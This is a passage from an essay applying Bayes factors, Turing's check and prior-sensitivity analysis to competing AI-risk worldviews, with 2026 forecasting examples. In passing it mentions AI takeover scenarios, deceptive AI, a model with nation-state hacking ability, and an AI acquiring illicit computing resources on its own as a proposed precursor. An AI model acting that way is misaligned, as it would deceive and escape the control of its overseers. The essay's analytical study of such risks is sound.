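The probabilities that each worldview gives to the possible outcomes must add up to 1. (In the first table, the high-risk column adds up to 1.001, but only because of rounding.) Turing discovered a less obvious check, which Good, in *A List of Properties of Bayes-Turing Factors*, includes among his theorems: if the hypothesis in the denominator is true, the Bayes factor has an average of exactly 1. In the running example, the low-risk view is in the denominator, so its probabilities are the ones to use:

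0.260 × 0.71 + 0.405 × 0.93 + 0.241 × 1.21 + 0.094 × 1.56 ≈ 1

The Bayes factors for all the possible outcomes should average 1 when weighted by the low-risk view's probabilities, because multiplying each factor by its denominator leaves the numerator, and the numerators are the high-risk view's probabilities, which add up to 1. To check the low-risk view's probabilities, the reciprocals of the factors should also average 1 when weighted by the high-risk view's probabilities.

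By the theorem, the Bayes factor in favour of a false view averages 1, which is surprising because the factor is usually below 1. If the low-risk view is true, for example, there is a 66.5% chance of an outcome that favours it. The average is still 1 because a factor above 1 raises the average more than an equally strong factor below 1 lowers it. Factors of 2 and 1/2 are equally strong evidence in opposite directions, but their average is 1.25. Measured in bits, they average zero, which is why expected evidence is calculated using logarithms.

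With four outcomes, the check is little more than addition. It is more useful for a forecaster whose computer model has thousands of possible futures. Sekulovski and colleagues suggest simulating many data sets under one hypothesis, calculating the Bayes factor in favour of the other for each, and checking whether the average approaches 1. When they deliberately used a wrong setting in the calculation, the average settled at about 3.16. They recommend simulating from the more general of the two hypotheses, because under a very specific one the average depends on rare outcomes with very large Bayes factors, which may never appear in the simulation.

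*B-B plot* (2026) checks the whole distribution of Bayes factors instead of only the average. A factor of 1.56, for example, should occur 1.56 times as often under the hypothesis in the numerator as under the one in the denominator. For hypotheses that overlap very little, *Optimality of the Half-Order Exponent in the Turing-Good Identities for Bayes Factors* (2026) recommends a version of the check that uses the square roots of the factors, because it is more stable. AI risk worldviews tend to overlap a lot, so the simple average is normally enough.

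The check can fail even when the arithmetic is right, if one view assigns zero probability to a result that the other allows. If the low-risk view ruled out a result far above the trend, the average would be only 0.853, and such a result would produce an infinite Bayes factor. Few people are that certain, so a small probability usually reflects their beliefs better than zero does. The check also can't show whether the weights are sensible, since absurd weights will pass as long as they add up to 1.

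### Common mistakes

A result far above the trend has a likelihood of 14.7% under the high-risk view as a whole, and 30% under fast progress, its best-fitting sub-hypothesis. If a supporter of the high-risk view compared the 30% with the low-risk view's 9.4%, the factor would be 3.2, twice the correct one. A supporter of the low-risk view could also use the 30%, since that view includes fast progress too, and the factor would then be exactly 1. Kass and Raftery warn against using the best-fitting likelihood when they define the marginal likelihood by "integrating (not maximizing)", where integration is the continuous version of a weighted average.

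The correct way to use the 3.2 is to average it with the factors for the other two sub-hypotheses. By another of Good's theorems, the Bayes factor for a composite hypothesis is the weighted average of the factors for its parts. Against the low-risk view, these are 3.19 for fast, 0.53 for steady and 0.32 for slow progress:

0.40 × 3.19 + 0.45 × 0.53 + 0.15 × 0.32 ≈ 1.56

People who always quote their best-fitting sub-hypothesis are in effect claiming probabilities that add up to more than 1. In the running example, they would claim 50% after a result below the trend, 50% after one on the trend, 40% after one above it and 30% after one far above it, for a total of 170%. Turing's check would then give an average of 1.7 instead of 1.

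An equally easy mistake is to treat the tenfold factor between fast and slow progress as a factor between the worldviews. *Bayesian updating in real life* suggests avoiding this by spelling out which specific claim an observation makes more plausible, compared with which other claim, and why, rather than just announcing that it "should be an update". It is then clear that "this makes fast progress more likely than slow progress" is a different statement from "this makes the high-risk view more likely than the low-risk view".

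Loose descriptions of the outcome also cause errors. Suppose that after a result far above the trend, someone records only that AI "did not disappoint", which covers every outcome except the first. The high-risk view gives this a probability of 81.5% and the low-risk view 74%, so the Bayes factor falls from 1.56 to 1.10. If the description covers all four outcomes, such as "a lab released something", the factor is exactly 1. *A Bayesian perspective on severity* quotes two psychologists' related warning that if a theory "did not constrain possible outcomes, the fit is meaningless."

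The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Effect on EQI of Partitioning the Outcome Space More Finely* proves that merging outcomes never increases the expected evidence and reduces it whenever the merged outcomes had different Bayes factors. If the running example had only two outcomes, "above or far above the trend" and "on or below the trend", the expected evidence under the high-risk view would fall by about a quarter, from 0.044 to 0.033 bits.

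Extra detail about a release helps only if the worldviews give it different probabilities. Splitting an outcome in two by tossing a coin leaves the expected evidence unchanged, as Good notes, and so does recording the weekday of a release. A very detailed description may make both likelihoods tiny, but only their ratio matters. The probability of the exact evidence in a criminal trial is often below 10⁻¹⁰⁰ whether or not the accused is guilty, and Good thought jurors would find it easier to judge the ratio directly. A forecaster can also judge the ratio for a release directly, but without averaging over the versions of each worldview, they need to be especially careful not to compare only the versions that come to mind most easily.

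## Adding up evidence over many releases

Labs publish many systems a year, but the combined evidence from their releases can stay weak. In the running example, one result far above the trend favours the high-risk view by a factor of 1.56. Ten such results together favour it by a factor of 2, which takes a person from 10% on the high-risk view to 18%. Multiplying the ten individual factors would wrongly give about 87 and take them to 91%.

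The two bags of coins make the mistake easier to see. Suppose someone draws a new coin from the same bag for every toss and puts it back afterwards. Each toss then gives about 0.01 bits of new evidence about the bag on average, so a thousand tosses give about ten bits. If they instead draw one coin and toss it a thousand times, they learn almost exactly what kind of coin it is but very little about the bag. Coins that land heads 80% of the time make up 40% of bag A and 30% of bag B, so even knowing for certain that the coin is of this kind favours bag A by a factor of only 4/3.

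AI progress is more like the single coin. In the running example it has one speed, every release reflects that speed, and each release changes the weights on the possible speeds within both views. After one result far above the trend, fast progress has a weight of 82% in the high-risk view and 64% in the low-risk view. The probability of another such result rises to 25.3% under the high-risk view and 20.8% under the low-risk view, so a second one has a Bayes factor of only 1.22.

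| Results far above trend, in a row | Product of single-release factors | Correct Bayes factor | Weight of fast progress, high-risk view | Weight of fast progress, low-risk view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 40% | 20% |
| 1 | 1.56 | 1.56 | 82% | 64% |
| 2 | 2.45 | 1.91 | 97% | 92% |
| 3 | 3.82 | 1.99 | 99% | 99% |
| 10 | 87 | 2.00 | 100% | 100% |

After three such results, people on both sides are almost certain that progress is fast and make nearly the same predictions about the next release, so its result can hardly favour either side.

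The correct factor comes from multiplying the likelihoods of all the releases within each sub-hypothesis before averaging over the weights. This assumes that the releases are independent once the speed of progress is fixed, which is generous. If several labs adopt the same new training method, their systems may beat the trend together, and the results are then weaker evidence, even about speed, than the table suggests.

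### A cap on the total

The previous section's limit of one bit for a single release applies to any number of them. Let R be the largest ratio of a sub-hypothesis's weight in the high-risk view to its weight in the low-risk view. If the two views share their sub-hypotheses and the predictions that follow from them, then

P(data | high-risk view) = Σ (weight in high-risk view) × P(data | sub-hypothesis)

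≤ R × Σ (weight in low-risk view) × P(data | sub-hypothesis) = R × P(data | low-risk view)

Dividing by the last term shows that the Bayes factor can't exceed R. The same argument with the smallest ratio gives a lower limit. Both limits hold whether the data is one benchmark score or every release of the next thirty years. In the running example, the ratios are 0.5, 0.9 and 2, so the Bayes factor always stays between 0.5 and 2.

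Statisticians would call such a Bayes factor inconsistent, because it settles at a finite value as data accumulate instead of growing until it identifies the true hypothesis. That value is the ratio of the prior weights that the two views gave to the true sub-hypothesis.

The expected total is even smaller than one bit. If somebody simply announced the true speed of progress, the expected evidence for the high-risk view, if that view is true, would be

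0.15 × log₂(0.5) + 0.45 × log₂(0.9) + 0.40 × log₂(2) ≈ 0.18 bits

Releases are indirect evidence about the speed, so on average they can't provide more evidence than learning the speed directly would. The first release provides 0.044 bits on average, and the second adds 0.028. If the low-risk view is true, the limit is also about 0.18 bits. A lifetime of capability releases would then provide a Bayes factor of about 1.13 on average.

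The cap is tightest for low-risk views that assume extreme capabilities. In *Why AI Won’t Kill Us by 2030, and Probably Ever*, the physicist and science-fiction writer Shahin Kaveh (2026) writes that he always assumed a collective of robots could surpass the best humans. He doubts that it would cause extinction, because moving enough material around the world to build a machine civilisation would take a long time and a worldwide attack is hard to prepare in secret. Someone with this view and someone who expects extinction could agree on how likely each speed of progress is. All the ratios would then be 1, and no capability release would favour either view.

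### When the cap fails

The limit is much higher if one view puts most of its weight on a sub-hypothesis that the other rejects. Suppose the low-risk view gives 90% to "AI will never match the best human researchers", to which the high-risk view gives no weight, and divides the remaining 10% among slow, steady and fast progress in the same proportions as before. Fast progress now has 2% of the weight in the low-risk view and 40% in the high-risk view, so the Bayes factor favouring the high-risk view can reach 20, or more than four bits. If AI never did match the best human researchers, the evidence for the low-risk view could grow without limit, because no sub-hypothesis in the high-risk view predicts that outcome.

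Evidence can also keep accumulating if the same sub-hypothesis leads to different predictions in the two views. Suppose that under fast progress, a result far above the trend has a probability of 30% in the high-risk view but only 25% in the low-risk view, because safety testing takes longer in the low-risk view. Even after everyone is convinced that progress is fast, each further result of this kind has a Bayes factor of 1.2, so ten of them would multiply the odds by about 6. Splitting fast progress into one version with short testing and another with long testing would restore the cap, but its size would depend on how differently the two views weight those versions.

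If all the listed sub-hypotheses predict badly over a long run of releases, most of the weight in each view shifts to the remainder, "something else". Nobody has said what the remainder predicts, or whether it predicts the same thing in both views, so a cap calculated from the listed weights is least trustworthy after a long series of surprises.

### Movement within and between views

The cap applies to the odds between the worldviews. A person's estimate of the risk can move further, because releases also change the weights within each view. Suppose the probabilities of catastrophe are as follows:

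| | Slow | Steady | Fast | Average before the release | After one result far above trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk view | 20% | 40% | 60% | 45% | 55.7% |
| Low-risk view | 1% | 2% | 5% | 2.3% | 3.8% |

Someone who gives the high-risk view a 10% probability starts with a total risk of 0.10 × 45% + 0.90 × 2.3%, or 6.6%. After a result far above the trend, their probability for the high-risk view rises to 14.8%, and their total risk rises to 0.148 × 55.7% + 0.852 × 3.8%, or 11.5%.

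The change in the odds between the views accounts for less than half of this increase. The total risk would have been 8.6% if only those odds had changed, and 9.0% if only the weights within each view had changed. The two changes reinforce each other because the person moves towards the high-risk view as that view becomes more pessimistic.

This person's estimate would be 2% if they were certain that progress was slow and 15% if they were certain it was fast. Releases alone can't push their estimate outside that range.

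People who are certain of one view also raise their risk estimates, from 45% to 55.7% for a believer in the high-risk view and from 2.3% to 3.8% for a believer in the low-risk view. The release makes both more worried, and both may want governments to act sooner, but their estimates still differ by a factor of about 15. A complaint that someone has "failed to update" is therefore ambiguous unless it specifies whether they failed to change their risk estimate within a view or their credence between the views.

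### The AI Futures Project's November update

When the AI Futures Project changed its mind in the autumn of 2026, it mostly moved within one worldview. In August, Lifland and colleagues had published forecasts for an AI so good at coding that the leading AI company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using it. Lifland's median was January 2030, with a 10% chance that it would arrive before June 2027 and a 10% chance that it would arrive after October 2070. Kokotajlo's median was November 2027, with a 10% chance that it would arrive after April 2030. So even close collaborators who share a worldview allowed for very different speeds. Lifland and colleagues also judged that events were moving about 70–90% as fast as *AI 2027* had predicted.

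Using METR's report on Anthropic, Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI was speeding up progress by an amount the scenario did not reach until five months later. Before the group moved its forecast to 2027 in November, even Kokotajlo, its most bullish member, had given only even odds that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would arrive before 2029. In the simulated futures that matched METR's estimate, the median arrival date was February 2027. Requiring the simulations to also match a 1.2-fold speed-up in May made the dates later, because it implied that the speed-up was growing more slowly.

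If an observation rules out more than 96% of the simulated futures, it had a probability of under 4% in the whole model and has a probability of 100% in the remaining futures. It therefore favours the remaining futures over the whole model by a factor of more than 25. The Bayes factor between the group's worldview and a rival may be much smaller. If the speed-up had a probability of 4% under the group's worried view and 1% under a calmer one, the Bayes factor would be only 4.

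Karthik Tadepalli (2026) points out in the blog post *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* that METR's report concerns the automation of AI research. People who expect superintelligence to take much longer usually dispute the next step, from an AI that excels at AI research to one that beats experts at nearly everything. They think this step needs data from other fields that AI researchers can't collect quickly. Those who hold this view had reason to base the probability they gave the report on their view of research automation, and to draw no conclusion about superintelligence. The report has a Bayes factor of about 1 for that dispute, whatever it implies about the speed of research.

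The Bayes factor is probably somewhat above 1 when the rival is Narayanan and Kapoor's view, because a large speed-up caused by AI is at least a step towards recursive self-improvement, which they agree would count against their view.

Even within a view, how far someone should update depends on what caused the acceleration. Tadepalli suspects that Anthropic also expanded the computing power it uses for experiments, and notes that growing it at twice the usual rate could by itself speed up progress by a factor of 1.24. He also distrusts the staff polls in which Anthropic's researchers reported working up to 12 times faster with AI. By his calculation, even a factor of 7 would mean that the company would rather lose 98% of its researchers than its frontier models. OpenAI asked its researchers about such trade-offs, and their answers imply a factor of about 1.3.

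Outsiders can't easily settle this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. Anyone who calculates a Bayes factor from the report has to average over those interpretations, which pulls the factor towards 1.

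The report was not entirely new information either. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) thought that many people were making updates they should have made months earlier, based on what Anthropic and OpenAI had said about their own pace. If he is right, the labs' statements and METR's report share a cause, and someone who already believed the labs should have updated much less in November. METR's report would still add some evidence, because METR is independent and a lab might exaggerate.

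Other people have changed their positions a lot. Mowshowitz reports that Christiano now thinks an AI takeover could come within 6–12 months and wants developers to pause. This too looks largely like a change within the same worldview, since Christiano was already worried about misaligned AI in 2021.

By the end of November, the remaining disagreement about speed was fairly small in places. In a podcast debate, Kokotajlo and the AI researcher Ege Erdil estimated the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that produces AI more competent than any human expert. Erdil said about 20%, and Kokotajlo said more than 50%. The host, Dwarkesh Patel (2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*), had expected more disagreement. If such an explosion happens before 2029, the Bayes factor in Kokotajlo's favour will be at least 2.5, and if it does not, the factor in Erdil's favour will be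 at least 1.6. The date of an intelligence explosion would not resolve a separate crux, which was how well AIs that vastly outnumber and outthink people would treat them, and how much comfort to take from the fact that current AIs mostly seem nice.

### Could evidence fail to accumulate at all?

The 2026 essay *Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities* goes further, arguing that the probability of an AI catastrophe is not canonical and that even a perfect Bayesian reasoner with unlimited computing power could not make it so. A probability is canonical, in the essay's sense, if all reasonable scientific frameworks arrive at roughly the same value given the available evidence. The probability of a large asteroid impact is canonical, even though nobody has witnessed one, because routine observations of orbits bear directly on it.

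The reasoner in the essay gives higher prior probability to hypotheses that take less code to write down, but the length of the code depends on the programming language. Stories of doom might be short in a language built around Yudkowsky's concepts and long in one built around those of the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who has compared developing superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. Two such reasoners could give most of their prior probability to opposite clusters of hypotheses, and moderate hypotheses would not necessarily bring their views closer. The length of a program that translates between the languages limits how much their priors can differ.

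In the running example, someone who gives the high-risk view a 99% probability starts with a total risk estimate of 44.6%, and someone who gives it 1% starts with 2.7%. Even the strongest evidence the cap allows would raise the second person's probability for the high-risk view only from 1% to about 2%.

#### Safe history

The essay calls the main obstacle evidential screening. A theory on which AI will eventually kill everyone and a theory on which it won't can both fit the history of AI so far, in which nothing of the kind has happened, so the likelihood ratio stays close to 1 and the priors barely change. According to the essay, even a thousand years of safe AI would not change this.

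Years without a catastrophe can add up to evidence for one view over another. Suppose catastrophe has a 10% chance each year on one view and a 0.1% chance on another. Each safe year then favours the safer view by a factor of 0.999/0.9, or 1.11. These factors multiply to about 2.8 after ten years and 23 after thirty. Safe history fits both views equally well only if catastrophe is very unlikely on both until AI reaches some level that it has not reached yet. Yudkowsky and Soares hold such a view, so the safe years so far are only weak evidence against it, though a thousand safe years with superintelligence would be strong evidence.

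The essay's mathematical appendix makes weaker claims than its main text. It defines screening, and its theorem about how far two frameworks can differ assumes that screening holds, so the theorem can't show that screening holds for AI. The cap gives one set of conditions under which something like screening holds: shared sub-hypotheses, shared predictions and similar weights. These conditions have to be checked for each pair of worldviews.

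#### One event, opposite readings

The essay also argues that the same event can raise the estimated risk under one framework and lower it under another, which it calls differential screening. In its example, a company deploys a model that finds many zero-day exploits, which are ways of attacking software through flaws its makers don't know about. Someone who holds the first framework takes this as evidence that AI's abilities are outrunning people's control over them, while someone who holds the second expects the warning to prompt governments to regulate in time.

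Yudkowsky, Soares and the writer Duncan Sabien recount a similar case from 2026, in which Anthropic found that its Mythos model could hack at the level of a nation state and then announced Project Glasswing, an attempt to head off a cybersecurity crisis. A pessimist could emphasize the model's reported hacking ability, while an optimist could emphasize Anthropic's response.

Bayesians with different views can revise their risk estimates in opposite directions on the same evidence, but these revisions happen within each view. Suppose view A puts the risk at 60% if control is falling behind and 30% if it is keeping up, and the exploits raise the probability that it is falling behind from 1/2 to 2/3. The risk under A rises from 45% to 50%. Suppose view B puts the risk at 1% if governments regulate in time and 4% if they don't, and the exploits raise the probability of timely regulation from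 1/2 to 2/3. The risk under B falls from 2.5% to 2%. If the exploits were equally likely under both views, the Bayes factor between the views is still 1.

Conservation of expected evidence is a test of such readings. Anyone who is reassured when a model finds many exploits must be slightly more worried if the next model finds none. Someone who would be reassured either way isn't updating on the evidence.

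From these opposite readings, the essay concludes that the gap between two frameworks behaves like a random walk, in which some observations widen the gap and others narrow it. If each observation moves the gap by the same amount, and a fraction q of them widen it, the expected number needed to close it is

gap / (step × (1 − 2q))

Closing a ten-bit gap between two frameworks in steps of 0.1 bits takes 200 observations if a quarter of them widen the gap, and 1,000 if 45% do. If more than half do, the gap grows and the frameworks will probably never agree.

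The essay doesn't measure q, so this describes what could happen and is not a forecast. It is also doubtful that the steps stay the same size, since in the running example the odds between the views almost stop moving after three surprising releases. Permanent disagreement is also hard to reconcile with the essay's ideal reasoners, who give some probability to every hypothesis a computer could express. Reasoners who give each other's mechanisms even a small probability should eventually make nearly the same predictions, though perhaps too late to be useful. A footnote in the essay mentions the exception, in which reasoners can disagree forever because each gives the other's mechanism a probability of exactly zero.

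#### Everyday evidence

One reply to the essay is that evidence about AI risk is everywhere. Aliens who had never seen a meteor hit their planet could work out from physics what a moon-sized one would do. Similarly, people who argue about AI catastrophe appeal to models of algorithms, economics and geopolitics, and everyday facts bear on all of these. A reasoner with unlimited patience should be able to resolve the argument using existing information, if necessary by simulating a million civilisations that build superintelligence.

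The author answered that the aliens agree about how meteors work, whereas people disagree about the mechanism by which AI would lead to doom or safety. Having plenty of data doesn't help if a theory of doom through deceptive AI and a theory of safety through stable institutions predict today's algorithms and politics equally well. Unlimited computing power would let the reasoner calculate its priors more precisely but would not supply the missing observations.

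This answer is right about ideal reasoners if the two theories fit everyday facts equally well. The author concedes that frameworks differ in accuracy on some of these facts, but expects a successful model to be modular, so its supporters can adopt a better account of algorithms or politics without changing their beliefs about catastrophe. The workshop behind the "Common Ground" essay gives some support to this expectation, though it covered only one pair of worldviews and the near future of AI, a much narrower subject than everything known about algorithms and institutions.

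The reply is stronger when applied to actual people, who have not worked out everything their beliefs imply. Gowers changed his mind largely by reading arguments that had existed for years. An ideal reasoner would have learned nothing from them. Some of the disagreement about AI risk may come from unfinished reasoning of this kind, and people can reduce that part without new observations.

The essay proposes that rival camps agree in advance on an observable precursor of catastrophe to restore ordinary learning from data. An example is an AI system acquiring $100 million of illicit computing resources on its own. The camps would also agree on whether the precursor should raise or lower everyone's estimate of the risk. To settle which camp is right, they also need to expect the precursor at clearly different rates. In the running example, a result far above the trend raises the risk under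 both views but provides only 0.645 bits of evidence for one over the other.

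## Testing how far the answer depends on the weights

Nobody measured the weights behind the Bayes factor of 1.56 for a result far above the trend. The simplest way to test how much they matter is to change only the high-risk view's weights in the running example and recalculate. The middle row of the table repeats the original weights. The last column is for someone who gave the high-risk view a 10% probability before seeing a result far above the trend.

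| High-risk weights (slow, steady, fast) | Below trend | On trend | Above trend | Far above trend | 10% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35, 0.50, 0.15 | 1.09 | 1.01 | 0.94 | 0.86 | 8.7% |
| 0.15, 0.45, 0.40 | 0.71 | 0.93 | 1.21 | 1.56 | 14.8% |
| 0.05, 0.25, 0.70 | 0.42 | 0.78 | 1.45 | 2.38 | 20.9% |

With the weights in the top row, the evidence reverses direction, and the most impressive result slightly favours the low-risk view. These weights would suit someone who thinks superintelligence will be deadly but expects it to take a long time. The AI Futures Project would presumably be near the bottom row. Yudkowsky and Soares, who describe the timing as a hard call, could be almost anywhere in the table. How far a release favours a high-risk view therefore depends on the weights its holder uses.

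Nearly all the variation comes from a single weight. Because the three weights add up to 1, the Bayes factor for a result far above the trend simplifies to

Bayes factor = (0.03 + 0.02 × weight of steady + 0.27 × weight of fast) / 0.094

Each percentage point of weight that the high-risk view moves from steady to fast progress adds about 0.027 to the Bayes factor. The factor passes 1 when that view gives fast progress a weight of roughly 20%, the same as in the low-risk view. So if two people disagree about which view a surprising release supports, they probably disagree about which camp expected fast progress more, which they could check by asking the camps.

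The low-risk view's weights are guesses too. If each of the high-risk view's original weights could be wrong by up to ten percentage points, the Bayes factor lies between 1.28 and 1.85. If the low-risk view's weights could also be wrong by that much, the range widens to between 0.99 and 2.60. The release therefore probably favours the high-risk view, but it could very slightly favour the low-risk view.

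More releases don't remove the dependence on the weights, because the Bayes factor still settles at a ratio of the original weights. After ten results far above the trend, it is 0.75, 2 or 3.5, depending on the version of the high-risk view.

### Dividing a view into more parts

Someone with no idea how fast AI will progress might give slow, steady and fast progress equal weights. A result far above the trend then has a marginal likelihood of (0.03 + 0.05 + 0.30)/3, or 0.127. Now suppose they split fast progress into two sub-hypotheses, one driven by better algorithms and the other by more computing power, that make the same predictions about releases. With equal weights on all four sub-hypotheses, the marginal likelihood rises to (0.03 + 0.05 + 0.30 + 0.30)/4, or 0.17.

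The Bayes factor relative to the original low-risk view has risen from 1.35 to 1.81, although nobody has learned anything about AI. The weight of fast progress went from a third to a half because it now has two entries in the list. Splitting slow progress instead would have reduced the factor to 1.09, and splitting fast progress into ten identical parts would have raised it to 2.73. Equal weights depend on how someone chose to write the list, so treating them as neutral is a mistake. People can make this mistake without writing down any numbers, if they judge a view by how many scenarios of each kind they can think of.

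The solution is to assign the weights before splitting the hypotheses. If fast progress has a weight of one third, its two versions must share that third. The marginal likelihood stays at 0.127 however they share it, unless the versions make different predictions. For example, if short safety testing gives the result a probability of 35% and long testing gives it 25%, an even split leaves the likelihood under fast progress at 30%, but an 80 to 20 split in favour of short testing raises it to 33%.

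The weight for a hypothesis that nobody had thought of should instead come out of the remainder. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Inductive Logic* give the example of a newly discovered disease that might explain a patient's symptoms. Before its discovery, the disease was part of the catch-all "some other cause".

### What statisticians do about it

Statisticians have known for decades that Bayes factors depend on such choices. Kass and Raftery explain that when estimating a quantity, the effect of the prior distribution (the continuous version of the weights) fades as the sample grows, so people can often choose a prior for convenience. The effect remains in a Bayes factor, however. Lovric (2025) proved in *The Bayes factor reversal paradox* that in one standard test, changing only the width of the prior can change which hypothesis the data favor.

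In *Holes in Bayesian Statistics*, Gelman and Yao (2020) object that a Bayes factor can depend strongly on parts of the prior that barely affect conclusions within a model. They accept Bayes factors for truly discrete alternatives, such as whether a suspect was at the scene of a crime, but not for choosing between models with continuous unknowns, especially when none of the models is likely to be correct. AI risk worldviews are closer to the second case, because the speed of progress is a continuous quantity that the running example cuts into three pieces, and every worldview is probably wrong somewhere.

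However, Yao and Gelman blame averaging over something the analyst has declined to model, rather than any fundamental problem with the Bayes factor itself. The average is a person's prediction if the weights express what that person expects, but if an analyst invented the weights to complete the calculation, the Bayes factor is partly invented too.

#### Report a range

Kass and Raftery recommend calculating the Bayes factor over a range of priors, for instance by halving and doubling the prior's spread. *On the Sensitivity of Bayes Factors to the Prior Distributions* (Sinharay and Stern, 2002) proposes a graphical method for studying how the Bayes factor changes with the prior. For the running example, a graph would only need to plot the Bayes factor against the weight of fast progress, since the other weights hardly affect it.

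A range also suits people who can't give exact weights. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, argues that a single probability mixes up randomness and ignorance. In Lohn's example, someone has seen only three sides of a die, one with a star and two blank. Lohn calls the strength of the evidence for rolling a star Belief, which is 1/6 because one of the six sides is known to have a star. The Plausibility of a star is 4/6, because only two sides are known to be blank. The person might estimate the probability as 1/3, since one of the three sides they saw has a star, but that number wouldn't show how little they know about the die.

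The same idea works for weights. Suppose someone with the high-risk view commits to at least 10% for slow, 30% for steady and 25% for fast progress, and leaves the other 35% unassigned. The Bayes factor for a result far above the trend would be 1.10 if all of that 35% went to slow progress, and 2.11 if it all went to fast progress. The result would therefore favor the high-risk view, though by an uncertain amount. If the person committed to only 15% for fast progress, with 45% unassigned, the factor could be as low as 0.81, so it would also be uncertain which view the result favored.

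Lohn warns that Belief and Plausibility are not always lower and upper bounds on a probability, particularly when they combine testimony from experts who contradict each other. They can be read as bounds when they come from one person's partly specified weights.

#### Ask for the predictions directly

The calculation uses the weights only to find the marginal likelihoods, so one can skip the weights and ask people who hold each view how probable they consider each outcome. This also avoids having to decide how to divide a view into sub-hypotheses. The method is less useful for a long series of releases, because one also needs to know how early outcomes would change the probabilities people give to later ones.

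Asking people for both their weights and their predictions helps check whether the two are consistent. Kass and Raftery mention Good's 1950 proposal that people consider imaginary observations to find out what they believe. For example, someone might give a result far above the trend a probability of 25%. With the likelihoods in the running example, this requires a weight of about 80% for fast progress. If that seems far too high to them, they need to change the 25%, the weight or the likelihoods. Yao and Gelman value priors partly for exposing such conflicts. They prefer to treat a prior as an assumption that people can test and revise, rather than as a personal belief that is beyond criticism.

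#### Agree on default weights

*Approximate Bayes factors and accounting for model uncertainty in generalised linear models* (Raftery, 1996) suggests a reference set of priors for cases with little prior information. Standard weights would at least stop each camp from choosing weights that suit it. Research communities do sometimes agree on a prior. Kass and Raftery report that this happened, after much research and discussion, with estimates of the number of bowhead whales.

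AI risk has no agreed prior. Equal weights are the obvious default, but they depend on which sub-hypotheses are listed. Yao and Gelman have never found the arguments for conventional priors convincing. In one of Lovric's examples, the default prior in widely used software gives a Bayes factor of almost exactly 1, while a somewhat narrower prior favours one hypothesis and a somewhat wider prior favours the other.

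#### Score later predictions instead

Yao and Gelman prefer stacking, a method that combines the predictions of several models to predict new data as well as possible. Unlike the usual Bayesian average, stacking doesn't assume that one of the models is true. With enough data, the Bayesian average ends up relying on a single model even if all of them are wrong.

The logarithm of a Bayes factor is a difference in prediction scores that includes the first predictions, which come straight from the original weights. Scoring the views only after updating them on some data makes the original weights matter much less. After three results far above the trend, the probability of a fourth is between 29.6% and 30.0% under the three versions of the high-risk view in the first table, and 29.7% under the low-risk view. Their scores would be practically equal from then on.

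That is a good reason to prefer stacking for forecasting the next release, but not for judging whether AI is likely to cause a catastrophe. Equal scores only confirm that releases no longer help distinguish between the views.

### Does a worldview have a likelihood at all?

Some philosophers and statisticians would object to the calculation whatever weights it used. Likelihoodists, such as the statistician Richard Royall and the philosopher Elliott Sober, hold that scientists should measure evidence only by ratios of objective likelihoods. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Likelihood Ratios, Likelihoodism, and the Law of Likelihood* explains that this excludes composite hypotheses, because likelihoodists consider the weights given to the parts of such hypotheses too subjective.

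*A Law of Likelihood for Composite Hypotheses* (Zhang, 2009) recounts Royall's example of a small clinical study. A new treatment succeeded in nine of 17 patients, while the standard treatment was thought to succeed in about 20%. Royall would compare only particular success rates, such as 50% with 20%, even though it seems natural to ask how strongly the result supports "the success rate is above 20%" over "it is 20% or less". He observed that the odds between two composite hypotheses can move in either direction, depending on the weights, unless every part of one hypothesis fits the data better than every part of the other. The two AI worldviews contain the same three parts, so this exception cannot apply to them, and the top and bottom rows of the first table show the odds moving in opposite directions.

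A strict likelihoodist might even reject the factor of 10 between fast and slow progress, because it is objective only if "fast progress" is defined as the row of probabilities in the running example. In ordinary usage, the phrase doesn't imply a 30% probability of a result far above the trend.

Bayesians accept subjective weights, which seems the better approach for AI risk. A worldview without weights makes no definite prediction about the next release, so no one could say whether the release was evidence for it. But the likelihoodists' complaint is a good reason to label each likelihood with the person whose probabilities it uses. The Stanford Encyclopedia's more general version of the law does this, and allows the label to be dropped only where everyone agrees. "A factor of 1.56 for the high-risk view" should then be "a factor of 1.56 for someone who holds it with these weights, against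 someone who holds the low-risk view with those".

#### Comparing the best-fitting parts

Zhang proposes a third rule, which needs no weights. It takes the sub-hypothesis that fits the data best within each composite hypothesis and compares the two. Bickel (2012), in *The Strength of Statistical Evidence for Composite Hypotheses*, derives a similar rule from the idea that people should infer the best explanation.

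Zhang uses two axioms to derive which hypothesis the data support. If every part of one hypothesis has a higher likelihood than every part of another, the data support the first. If the data support a narrow hypothesis over a rival, they also support any broader hypothesis that the narrow one implies. Zhang considers it natural to use the ratio to measure the strength of the evidence, but does not derive this from the axioms.

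In Royall's clinical study, the best-fitting success rate is 9/17 under the hypothesis that the rate is above 20%, and 20% under the other hypothesis. The likelihood ratio between these two rates is 91 in favour of the higher one. Averaging the likelihood over the rates each hypothesis allows, with equal weight on every rate, would give a ratio of about 274. Both ratios indicate strong evidence, but the second is about three times the first.

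For the AI worldviews, the ratio is exactly 1 after any outcome and any series of releases, because the two views contain the same sub-hypotheses. This supports the claim that releases are weak evidence, but only by ignoring the weights. A low-risk view that gave fast progress a weight of one in a million would get the same score as one that gave it 90%. Including an unrestricted "something else" in a view would make the problem worse. No other view could then score higher, because "something else" surely includes some hypothesis that made the observed result certain.

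### Are such probabilities too unreliable to use?

Narayanan and Kapoor raise a more practical objection in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways. The forecaster can count similar past events, but nothing similar enough to extinction by AI has happened. The forecaster can deduce the probability from a trusted model, as scientists partly do for asteroid impacts, but nobody has such a model of AI and society. The third way is to rely on personal judgement, and they call the resulting estimates "feelings dressed up as numbers".

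A good track record on ordinary forecasts would be weak evidence that someone can judge the probability of very rare events. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a figure below 1%. With a common scoring rule, it would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that the other is better. They argue that a government can't adequately justify to the public restricting people's freedom because of such an estimate.

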